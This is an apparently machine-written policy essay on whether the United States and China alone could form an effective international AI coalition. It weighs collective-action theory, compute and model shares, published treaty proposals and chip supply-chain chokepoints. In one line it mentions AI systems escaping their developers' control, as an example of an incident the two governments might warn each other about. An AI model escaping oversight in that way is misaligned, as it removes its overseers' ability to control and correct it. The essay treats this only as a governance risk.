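# Whether the United States and China Alone Could Form an Effective AI Coalition

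## What a minimal effective coalition is, and what the United States and China hold

Since about 2023, governments and researchers have proposed various international agreements on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of the proposals include the United States and China, because companies in those two countries train most of the leading models and each government treats the other as its main competitor in the field. The proposals differ on who else has to take part. The basic question is whether an agreement would work if only the United States and China signed it.

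Whether a coalition is effective depends on its goal. Two governments can set up a hotline without anyone else, but they probably can't stop a technology from spreading to a third country just by promising each other not to use it. A coalition is effective if its members achieve a stated goal by keeping their agreement, given how outsiders are likely to behave. It is minimal if removing any one member would make it fail. Here, a two-party arrangement means an agreement, binding or not, whose only parties are the United States and China.

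### Necessary and sufficient

People who say that AI governance "comes down to" the United States and China may mean that both states are necessary, so the goal fails if either is left out, whoever else joins. Or they may mean that the two are sufficient, so they can achieve the goal with no one else. The two states can be necessary without being sufficient, but people often treat evidence that they are necessary, such as their large shares of chips and models, as proof that they are sufficient.

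Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, hold the first claim and reject the simple form of the second. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans, and their draft treaty treats both states as essential. But they guess that an American pause alone might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China agreement without global enforcement would fall to the next closest developer, "likely in a couple of years". (They also concede that nobody knows how far today's frontier is from superintelligence, so it is unclear what that developer would have reached by then.)

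If these guesses are right, the same two-party deal would be enough for a two-year pause but not for the decades-long halt proposed in the draft treaty, so the coalition's goal has to include a duration.

Scher and colleagues also think that a coalition led by the two states, if it were worried enough, could draw in the other potential developers or suppress their work. On this view, the two states could build an effective coalition, but they would not be one by themselves if everyone else carried on as before. Someone could accept one of these claims and deny the other, so it matters which one a proposal relies on.

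A goal may also have more than one minimal coalition. If the United States and its allies could limit frontier training in China by withholding chips, China's signature might be useful for a cap but would not be necessary. A state is necessary only if every workable coalition includes it, not just the obvious one.

### Why a small group might act without the rest

The "two are enough" view draws on a theory of collective goods that is older than AI. Everyone in a group enjoys a collective good, such as clean air, once anyone supplies it, which encourages free riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* broadly defines a free rider as someone who receives a benefit without contributing to its production.

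Mancur Olson, an American economist, argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups tend to undersupply collective goods even when every member wants them. He made an exception for what he called a privileged group, in which at least one member gains so much from the good that it would provide it alone. A UC San Diego lecture gives an example from American sugar policy. Seventeen large plantations grow more than half of the sugar, so each gets about $73.5 million from a programme worth $2.5 billion. That gives them good reason to lobby for the programme even if the other 12,983 growers do nothing.

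For a cap on training, neither superpower seems to be in the plantations' position. If pausing alone gains about six months, a state that does so gives up a great deal for very little. Olson's category of the intermediate group fits better. In such a group, no single member will supply the good alone, but the members are few enough to notice who is shirking.

Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) gives a way to count how many members such a group needs. It starts with ice-hockey players who would not wear helmets when the choice was left to each of them, in part because many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. Schelling was interested in situations where each person prefers one option whatever the others do, yet everyone would be better off if enough people took the other one. His number *k* is the size of the smallest group whose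 members come out ahead by all taking the option they'd rather avoid, even if everyone outside the group free-rides.

To see how *k* works, suppose each of ten equal states can either restrain its AI training or race. Each state that chooses restraint loses 5 points but gives all ten states, including itself, 2 points of extra safety.

| States that restrain | Payoff to each state that restrains | Payoff to each state that races |
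|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | +1 | 6 |
| 4 | +3 | 8 |
| 10 | +15 | – |

Whatever the others do, a state does 3 points better by racing, because it saves the 5 points it would give up by restraining and loses only the 2 points it would get from its own restraint. So with no agreement, all ten states race and get nothing. Two states that restrain together lose a point each, but three gain a point each, even if the other seven race and get 6 points each, so *k* is 3.

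The table also shows why a coalition with no spare member can be more stable than a bigger one. In a coalition of four, any member can quit and collect 6 instead of 3, because the remaining three still gain by carrying on. In a coalition of three, if one member quits, the other two lose by carrying on. If they then quit too, the first to quit ends up with 0 instead of 1, so it has a reason to stay. This depends on verification, because the others must be able to see that a member has quit.

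The case for a two-party deal rests on the fact that states are unequal. In a modified example, restraint by either the United States or China gives every state 4 points, and the state restraining itself still gives up 5. Either one acting alone loses a point overall. If both act, each gets 8 points and gives up 5, which leaves it 3 points ahead, so *k* falls to 2. The other eight states get 8 points each without restraining themselves, but the two have little reason to mind.

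But *k* only indicates whether the members gain, which depends on how the benefit adds up. In the example, each state's restraint helps a bit regardless of what the rest do. Suppose instead that the 8 points arrive only if nobody anywhere trains a model above some limit. Then one outsider's training run wipes out the benefit, and the two states that held back each lose 5 points. Economists call this kind of benefit a weakest-link good. Much of the disagreement about two-party deals is about which kind of good is at issue, and the answer varies by goal.

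### Four goals

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) lists reasons why rivals have cooperated on strategic technologies before. The first is that some risks, such as cross-border crime, are too large for any single actor to manage. The paper cites agreements between China and the United States to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency. It also distinguishes coordination, where states agree on an aim and pursue it in parallel, from collaboration, where they do something jointly. An international statement of shared intent is an example of coordination, while a joint test of an AI model by two governments' safety institutes is collaboration and requires much more trust.

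Four goals, in rising order of difficulty, cover most of what people want from a US–China agreement on AI.

1. Warning each other of AI incidents, for instance when an AI system escapes its developer's control or attacks computers in the other country. The benefit goes mainly to the two states that exchange the warnings, so it's hard to see who else would have to join. A warning channel does not cover an accident at a laboratory in a third country, unless one of the two happens to hear of it.

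2. Keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions. Each state promises something about its own arsenal, which makes this coordination in the sense above. Bucknall and colleagues note that the American and Chinese leaders reached an agreement of this kind in November 2024. Seven other states have nuclear weapons, so two signatures can be enough for a goal about the United States and China and still fall well short of one about the world.

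3. Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state actors, such as detailed help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. This is close to a weakest-link good. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters its developer has published, so that anyone with enough hardware can run or modify it, and no government can recall it afterwards. Two states can manage the problem for as long as only their own companies have the capabilities in question.

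4. Capping or halting frontier training. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and each operation is one FLOP. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24.

The cap in that last proposal is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both exceed the limit several times over, though neither was the most capable model of its day. The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, which a mid-sized company or university almost anywhere could afford, and most of these institutions are outside the United States and China. A looser cap that caught only the largest training runs would affect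 far fewer countries, which is one reason disagreements over membership are often about where to set the threshold.

### What the two states hold

Compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and the calculation they supply. Analysts usually measure it in H100-equivalents, which rate every chip by its peak speed relative to an H100. A country's share depends on whether one counts the chips located there, those its companies own or those its companies use, and it isn't always clear from published figures which count was used.

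The latest estimate of AI compute by location comes from *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch estimated in October 2026, from customs records and domestic production data, that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share appears to be growing. *Chart of the Week*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data and is a weaker source than Epoch, gives the United States 60 to 63% of each year's new compute from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. It also reports that China received 18% of the chips by number, but a smaller share of the compute because its chips were slower.

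An older count by location, from Epoch AI, put China higher, at 15% of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025, with the United States at about three-quarters. The older figure comes from a list of known clusters and the newer one from trade flows, so the difference between them is not evidence that China's share fell. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch's data on verified systems, cautioned that the Chinese numbers are lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

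Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* dataset. This is a minimum for American ownership because it excludes all other American firms. The dataset credits chips to the cloud company that owns them, even when a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic rents them. It does not account for where the chips are, and American cloud companies often build abroad. It also excludes chips smuggled into China, which Epoch's median estimate puts at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, or roughly a third of all the compute China had.

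China's share is slightly larger if compute is counted by who uses it rather than where it is. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) pointed out that customers can rent machines remotely, so a machine's location doesn't settle who runs work on it. In November 2026, *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated that about a fifth of China's compute comes from data centres abroad. Most of the visible part of that is in Johor, Malaysia. If the other four-fifths is the 10% of the world's compute located in China, China's total share is about an eighth. These estimates are uncertain, since the same newsletter had put the rented portion at more than a third in April, and in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* it was confident in its total only to within an order of magnitude.

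The United States and China together host more than 80% of the world's AI compute. The United States hosts about seven times as much as China on the figures of October 2026, and five times as much on those of May 2025. On the newer figures, all other countries combined host around 18%, which is more than China does. Some of that compute belongs to American companies and some of it serves Chinese customers, so Washington and Beijing have more influence over it than its location suggests. Even so, if compute were the only test, the United States would clearly be necessary to any coalition to cap training, while the case for China would be much less clear.

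The case that China is necessary rests more on what its developers do with their compute than on how much they have. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable AI models released in 2025, of which 50 came from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from France, Canada, Britain and Hong Kong. The United States and China together account for up to 84% of the total. Their share may be lower because the survey assigns a model to every country where one of the model's authors works, so it can count a joint model twice.

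These counts change as Epoch, which maintains the underlying list, adds older models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), citing South Korea's science ministry, lists 59 American, 35 Chinese and 8 South Korean models for 2025. "Notable" is also a looser standard than "frontier", since a model can qualify by being widely cited. Weighting the models by training compute better reflects the frontier and shows the two states in an even stronger position. A chart by the commentator Dror Poleg, built on the same list and updated in August 2026, shows the United States and China with nearly all of the estimated training compute. Developers based outside both countries therefore have a real but small presence for now.

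All of these are shares of what exists today, but the stock of chips is growing quickly. Stanford HAI finds that world AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continues, around 70% of the compute in use a year from now will come from chips not yet installed. A single company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. That makes it a chokepoint, a supplier of an input that few or no others can provide, and whoever controls a chokepoint can slow or stop everyone downstream. A chokepoint state is one whose firms hold such a position in making advanced AI chips. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are the main ones aligned with the United States. None of them comes near either superpower in compute or leading models, so a coalition chosen only by those two measures would leave out all four.

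## The case that the United States and China are enough

*The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, made an early case for choosing the members by those two measures. Kissinger was US secretary of state in the mid-1970s, when Washington and Moscow were negotiating limits on their nuclear missiles, and Allison is a political scientist at Harvard. They wrote that there were "just two AI superpowers", because only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. The paper argued that the two governments therefore had only a short time to agree on guidelines against the most dangerous advances and uses of AI.

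Their request was modest. They wanted Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to talk privately, perhaps right after a summit in San Francisco that November. Each would explain how he saw the risks of AI, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it was stopping its companies from exporting those risks. A group of American and Chinese scientists would advise on the next round of talks.

Kissinger and Allison thought talks between two rivals had a better record than global schemes. In 1946 the United States proposed a UN authority that would own all atomic weapons, including American ones, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Later nuclear agreements required smaller concessions. The two countries remained enemies, but as "duopolists" both wanted to keep the weapons away from other states that might threaten them. Kissinger and Allison believed that several AI proposals of 2023,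 including a call for a global governing body, repeated the mistake of the 1946 plan because leading states would have to give up part of their sovereignty.

They argued that the United States and China should start, but they didn't think an agreement between the two would be enough permanently. They described the US–China talks as only part of a wider conversation and wrote that "in the longer run, a global AI order will be required". That order would include an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Formal negotiations would begin among "countries with advanced AI programs", which could mean more than two.

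### Why two might be enough

Other writers have since laid out arguments that a deal between the two countries could work without further members, rather than serve only as a useful start. They begin with the concentration of advanced AI in the United States and China. Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, writes of a US–Chinese "duopoly on advanced AI". His *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) adds that Europe really has only one AI company, France's Mistral, whose most advanced model stood 114th on a public ranking in June.

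Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, made a stronger claim in an interview with The Wire China in May 2026. He said that no country besides the United States and China has an independent "tech stack", roughly the whole chain of chips, data centres and models that AI needs. If so, a talented laboratory elsewhere still depends on a supplier in one of the two. (It is not obvious that the United States passes this test, given its reliance on TSMC.)

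Two countries should also be able to reach an agreement faster than twenty. Kissinger and Allison thought that AI was moving too fast for traditional arms control, which took decades, and that limits had to be in place before governments built AI into their security systems.

Once the United States and China have reached an agreement, each can bring in its own partners. Friedman's *The one danger that should unite the US and China* (2025) gives the most detailed account of how this would work. Thomas Friedman, a New York Times columnist, developed the proposal with Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft. Washington and Beijing would put a "trust adjudicator" inside every AI-enabled system they build together. Before the system acted, the adjudicator would check the action against written laws, such as those on theft and fraud, or, where no law applied, against widely shared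 moral principles. The two governments would call the result a zone of trusted AI and tell everyone else to comply if they wanted to trade or connect with it.

This pressure would work best on companies that need American or Chinese customers. It would have less effect on a criminal group that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware. Friedman seems aware of this problem, because he contrasts nuclear weapons, which a few governments owned, with AI, which private companies build and sometimes give away. He proposes that the two countries help create a way for members of the zone to protect themselves from those who stay out.

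The last step in the argument is that the two rivals share an interest in stopping dangerous systems from spreading. Mallaby separates two threats that American debates about China often treat as one. The first is China itself, which he would handle through deterrence, as the United States handled the Soviet Union. The second is criminals and terrorists, whom both governments want to keep away from powerful models. Someone who completely distrusts Beijing on the first threat can still want a deal on the second. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that, after the Beijing summit of May 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting hold of the models.

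Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), describe the relationship between the two countries as a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to wait for the stag if he expects the other to wait, and goes after the hare if he doesn't. In the earlier example of ten states, each state did better by racing whatever the others did, so a promise of restraint needed some threat behind it. In a stag hunt, two players who trust each other have no reason to cheat, so good communication might be nearly enough for them to cooperate.

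The stag hunt seems about right for exchanging warnings or keeping models from terrorists. It's doubtful that it fits a cap on frontier training, because a state that races alone may hope to gain far more than it would by cooperating. Donald Trump said in July 2026 that whoever wins the AI race is "probably going to win, period", a remark that Greminger (2026) quotes with some alarm in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*. A leader who believes this has a reason to cheat even on a partner he trusts.

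Ferguson thinks China has its own reason to bargain soon. China is behind in AI, and Ferguson argues that this leaves it exposed to an American cyberattack, so it should want limits now. But a state that is behind may also refuse limits that would preserve its disadvantage. The Soviet Union did not feel ready to discuss limits on its missiles until it had caught up with the United States. Ferguson concedes in the paper's abstract that there is little sign of an agreement.

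Mallaby also supplies the best counterexample to the claim of a shared interest. He worries about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. China might control a similar model at home to protect its domestic internet, yet still let companies export an open-weight version because it would cause more trouble in the West. Both governments would then oppose the spread of such models within their own borders, but not necessarily everywhere. Mallaby takes this as a reason to negotiate common standards.

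Two of his friends disagree with him. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, doubts the comparison with nuclear treaties, because people can tell a bomb from a power station but the same AI model can do both harmful and useful work. That would be a problem for an agreement of any size. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip export controls at the White House, expects China's shortage of chips to hurt it more as training runs grow, and would rather let the American lead widen. McGuire's view challenges China's place in the coalition, because if export controls can hold China back, Washington doesn't need China's signature for a cap.

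### Two parties against six

Adding parties can complicate bargaining because any two of them may have a dispute to settle. A deal between the United States and China involves only one pair. Adding Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would bring the number of pairs to fifteen, since *n* parties form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

Suppose each state has an 80% chance of accepting a given text, independently of the others. The chance that two states both accept is 64% (0.8²), and the chance that six states all accept is about 26% (0.8⁶). Under these assumptions, adding four fairly willing partners cuts the chance of a deal by more than half.

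But this result depends mostly on the assumption that the states decide independently. The four additional states are all aligned with the United States, and a government that relies on American protection is more likely to sign once the United States has. In the table below, the chance that the United States and China both accept stays at 64%, while the likelihood that the other four follow varies.

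| Chance that each of the four signs, once Washington and Beijing have | Chance that all six sign |
|---|---|
| 80% (independent) | 26% |
| 95% | 52% |
| 100% | 64% |

If the allies always follow, adding them to the coalition takes no extra effort. This supports the two-power view's claim that each leader can bring its partners, but it also weakens the case for leaving those partners out.

Decisions can also depend on each other in ways that hurt the larger group. The last of six states to sign knows that the other five are waiting, and can demand concessions. If each state accepts 80% of the time, the chance that all six accept could be anywhere from 0% to 80%, depending on how their refusals overlap. It is 80% if they always refuse on the same occasions, and 0% if their refusals are spread out so that at least one state refuses every time. For two states, the range is only 60% to 80%. A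 smaller group's odds are therefore easier to predict, though not always better.

The two-party deal is more likely to be signed, but it may be less likely to work. If each party decides independently, the six-party deal has a 26% chance of coming about and the two-party deal has a 64% chance, which makes the six-party deal 41% as likely. The two-party deal is then the better choice if, once in force, it is more than 41% as likely as the six-party deal to achieve the goal. If each ally follows Washington 95% of the time, that threshold rises to about 81%. A two-party deal would easily meet either threshold for an incident hotline, but it might meet neither for a goal that one outsider can wreck.

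The United States and China could sign a deal first and then invite other countries to join. If the others refuse, the original deal still stands. Most published proposals take roughly this approach.

Some evidence counts against the idea that two parties bargain quickly. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, reports that the United States and China took more than a year to negotiate a single sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, attributes this partly to China's general suspicion of American proposals to reduce risk. He also says that Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so agreeing to it would set Beijing apart from Moscow. Russia thus made the bargain harder without being a party to it, an effect that is missed by counting only the pairs of negotiating countries.

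### Going first, making the rules, or acting alone

Proposals for a US–China deal differ in the role they give other countries. In some, the United States and China move first and other states join as partners. In others, the two write the rules and everyone else follows them. A few include only the two countries.

Sullivan wants the United States and China to go first. He calls them the only AI superpowers and concludes that they must deal with each other directly, but he does not say that this would be enough. Scott Singer, who studies AI in China at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the two countries cannot make AI safe on their own. His example is physical security at biological laboratories, which every country with such laboratories would have to improve. He wants the United States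 and China to build a foundation for the others. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, also hopes for a quiet convergence between the two, but he supports a global compact on extreme AI risk.

Mundie used similar language in Friedman's May 2026 New York Times column, *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe*. He says that American and Chinese companies were the first to build AI agents able to attack software, so the two countries "must take the lead" in controlling how such systems spread and in building defences. This claim is milder than the 2025 one about a zone that others must obey.

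Several writers have called for a treaty between Trump and Xi. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, appealed to Trump's wish to be a peacemaker and proposed an "AI deal" with China. A more detailed op-ed in the South China Morning Post the same spring proposed a conditional treaty, which would limit development only when models came close to posing a global threat. The condition is meant to get around the disagreement over when that will happen, because someone who expects it in thirty years gives up little by signing today. A worldwide network of AI safety institutes, expanded to include China, would judge whether a model was safe, and governments would use control over compute to make developers cooperate.

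The op-ed claims that once China and the United States lead, "the rest of the world will follow", but it doesn't explain how this would happen. The treaty also relies on institutes in other countries to decide when the limits apply, so even if only two leaders signed it, they would need help from others to run it.

The calls continued through 2026. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, asked Trump to secure a strong international agreement when Xi came to Washington in September. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, supported the talks in *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*, arguing that agreements with China could stop dangerous AI development abroad. In September, The Jakarta Post's *Donald Trump and Xi Jinping should align on AI* compared preparing now to buying insurance. These pieces are good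 evidence that the idea has reached people with very different politics, including some close to the administration. They mostly argue that the two leaders should meet and agree, and do not settle whether an agreement between the two countries would be enough.

Mallaby goes further and would have the two powers make rules for everyone. He imagines both governments reviewing AI models before release and controlling how companies release them, much as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. The standard would rule out open weights for those models. If the United States and China agreed on this, he says, "everybody else would have to sign up", because no other country has an independent tech stack. This is probably the closest a well-known author has come to claiming that the two countries are enough. But Mallaby is predicting that others would join, and he does not claim that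 the deal would work if they stayed out. He also says he isn't certain of his position or of getting a deal.

Ferguson also wants the United States and China to use their duopoly to create a non-proliferation regime, like the nuclear one, for models at the level of Mythos. The two superpowers would start the regime, but such a regime exists to bind other countries. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also puts the two in charge. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), its executive council would consist "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China.

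Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, expects much the same result without a treaty. In Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI*, he predicts that each government will first set its own national safety standards, as it did for medicines and aircraft. The two will then discuss how to stop North Korea or some other country from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, and will put pressure on the rest of the world. His forecast assumes that both governments would restrain their own companies anyway, which avoids the hardest negotiation.

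In RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025), Jason Hausenloy, an independent AI safety researcher, proposes that Trump and China agree to prevent superintelligence while competing freely on ordinary AI. He thinks the United States could enforce the deal by finding large data centres through their power use and threatening cyberattacks on any that broke the rules. He also says that it could, if required, stop China "or anyone else" unilaterally. If that were true, the smallest effective coalition would be the United States alone, and China's agreement would only make enforcement easier. But threatening a nuclear-armed state's data centres would probably be harder than he suggests.

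The proposal with the strictest membership is a joint laboratory. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that disarmament suits AI badly because a country that gives up advanced AI also loses the medicines and economic growth it might bring, whereas one that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on something else. AI models are easy to share, though, because copying one costs almost nothing and doesn't take it away from the owner. If each superpower always gave the other its best model, neither could get ahead. But either could hide its best model and hand over a worse one.

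Goldstein and Salib propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one and making the result the best in the world. They suggest combining OpenAI and DeepSeek under the name OpenSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into the new laboratory, which would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the computing power that runs finished models (inference compute) roughly equally, since the same model is worth much less to a country that can run far fewer copies.

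The plan gives no other state a role, and perhaps needs none for its main goal, which is to keep either superpower from dominating the other. Ordinarily, only those two can break the bargain. But the guarantee holds only while the joint laboratory stays ahead of everyone. If a company overtook it, quite possibly an American one, the problem would return. The United States might also be reluctant to accept the compute split. If the split covered all the compute that the two countries host, the United States would have to give up more than 40% of its share, according to October 2026 estimates. The plan would also do little to stop dangerous models from spreading to third parties, since it treats leaks between the two sides as an advantage.

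It's hard to find anyone who defends the strict version of the two-power view for that problem or for a global cap on training. On the strict version, an agreement between two states would work even if the rest of the world carried on as it liked. Despite its headline, the newspaper column *Trump and Xi alone may have the chance to stop AI* opens with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as its model, and that treaty depends on promises from well over a hundred states. People who want a complete ban on superintelligence don't hold the strict view either. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for monitoring and strict enforcement because some nations might be reckless enough to carry on.

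The United States and China may also be unable to form a coalition with real obligations. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, says he thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel" instead, where each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons and the two exchange testing methods and warnings of new threats. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. This approach doesn't require trust or depend on either side keeping a promise. But the two countries would not yet be a coalition in the sense used here, because each would act the same way whatever the other did.

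### What Beijing and Chinese scholars have said

Chinese officials accept that the two countries have a special position. In May 2026 the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called them the two great powers in AI and said that they must work together to develop and regulate it, according to a news page of the crypto exchange MEXC, a weak source on diplomacy. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai says in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) that the May summit helped to put AI issues on a more pragmatic footing.

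Neither statement says that the two should decide for others, and Beijing's official position is that they should not. On 28 September 2026, days after Xi's visit to Washington, Guo called the new AI dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for global governance. In the same answer, he said China wants the United Nations to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. So China appears to treat the dialogue as a supplement to a wider system, which is closer to Kissinger and Allison's view than to Mallaby's.

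The evidence on what Chinese experts think in private is thin. Mallaby had about 30 conversations during eight days in China in 2026 and was surprised by how often people raised AI safety without prompting. One chief executive said his company might not be able to keep publishing its models' weights for much longer. But the translator of Mallaby's book warned that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except going faster. Concern about the risks is also not the same as support for a pact between two governments that the rest of the world would have to obey.

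Beijing's preference for the UN may be partly self-interested. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, points out that while Washington dismisses global governance of AI, China's influence inside international organisations is bound to grow. He adds that the organisations themselves may lose influence.

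## The case that allied chip-supplying states must be members

Models and compute both depend on a steady supply of new chips, and neither the United States nor China can yet make the most advanced chips alone. People who want Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea in the coalition begin with what those countries' chip companies could do if their governments did not join.

### One chip, from design to data centre

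American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips, according to a MIRI post on how a halt to superintelligence could survive some countries refusing to join. The US government can stop Nvidia from selling to a given country, but it can't stop that country from designing its own chips, as Huawei does in China.

A factory, or fab, then makes the chip from the design. TSMC has a near-monopoly on this work and does it in very few plants, according to MIRI, so Taiwan's government could in principle cut off nearly any buyer. But Samsung in South Korea can also make advanced processors and might take some of the orders that TSMC refused.

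A lithography machine uses light to print circuits onto a wafer, and shorter wavelengths print finer detail. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres, while older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nanometres or longer. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says that advanced lithography machines come almost exclusively from ASML. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, so it could keep anyone outside the coalition from equipping a new fab.

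Japan supplies chipmakers with many different products. Tokyo Electron makes the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals, and Shin-Etsu makes wafers. Brookings lists optics, measuring equipment, wafers and other materials among the goods the American chip industry buys from Europe, Japan and South Korea. The Japanese government could halt production at a fab by withholding some of these goods, but the length of the stoppage would depend on the product, since some have other makers.

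The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that sits beside it and feeds it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate HBM production. At a packaging plant, TSMC mounts the finished stacks and the processor on a shared base by a process called CoWoS. The chip needs this packaging before it can go into a server and on to a data centre, most likely one owned by an American cloud company.

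| Step | Main suppliers | Governments that would have to refuse an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and other US firms | United States, unless the outsider designs its own |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan, and South Korea if Samsung took the orders |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea and the United States |
| Other equipment and materials | Japanese, American and European firms | Depends on the product |

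Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the chip supply chain with the nuclear one. Each good that nuclear exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three.

How many governments have to cooperate depends on the number of suppliers at each step of chip production. A sole supplier can stop the chip from being made by refusing to sell, but if there are several, all of them have to refuse, because the outsider needs only one willing seller. To block the memory step, for example, both the United States and South Korea would have to stop sales, because the outsider could otherwise buy from Micron or SK Hynix.

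A chip has to pass through every production step, so blocking one step is enough to stop an outsider from getting it. This complicates the claim that all four allies are necessary. If Taiwan and South Korea refuse to fabricate an outsider's chips, it makes little difference this year whether Japan sells that outsider wafers, so Taiwan largely controls who gets advanced chips now. The outsider might respond by building its own fab. A Dutch refusal to sell it lithography machines would then matter most, so the Netherlands largely controls who could make advanced chips later.

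### Proposals that name the suppliers

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, gives the clearest list of required states. His proposed Secure Chips Agreement borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that don't meet the IAEA's safeguards. Under Belfield's agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state until it met the safeguards of a new international AI agency.

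The agreement would grow out of existing export controls in four phases. Members would first give each advanced chip an identity number and log its transfers in a registry. They would then audit suppliers at random to check for diverted chips, and later require security features on the chips, such as a way to verify location. They would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the final phase.

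Belfield thinks the agreement needs the active participation of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. His list omits China, though the previous proposals all treat both China and the United States as indispensable. He sees an advantage in having every leading developer in the same agency, since none could then undercut the others on safety. But he expects general hostility, Chinese anger at the export controls and fears of Chinese spying to prevent this, so he considers an agency of American allies more likely.

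MIRI's list is different because a worldwide halt needs the countries that already have many chips as well as those that make them. The list includes countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands in addition to the United States and China. MIRI thinks that if China, the United States and their close allies joined, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware.

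Belfield would let compliant countries keep training large models, while a country that refused would fall behind as its chips aged. This penalty is workable against a state that wants to compete, but less useful against one that already has enough chips to do something dangerous, which is the case MIRI worries about.

### Supply: who could equip an outsider or a cheat

If the United States and China agree to cap training but the four suppliers stay out, a third country that wants to exceed the cap can order chips from TSMC with memory from SK Hynix. Belfield compares such a "compute haven" to a tax haven, and argues that states with rules of their own wouldn't want to supply a country that undercut them. This assumes the suppliers have adopted those rules, and a supplier outside the deal may not have.

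The suppliers could also equip a party that secretly broke its promise. This risk differs between the two sides. China already gets little advanced equipment from American allies because of export controls that depend on their cooperation. Belfield attributes that cooperation partly to alliance politics and partly to a shared concern about China's capabilities. That concern might fade if Beijing became a treaty partner, and companies that have lost Chinese customers would have a good argument for selling to them again.

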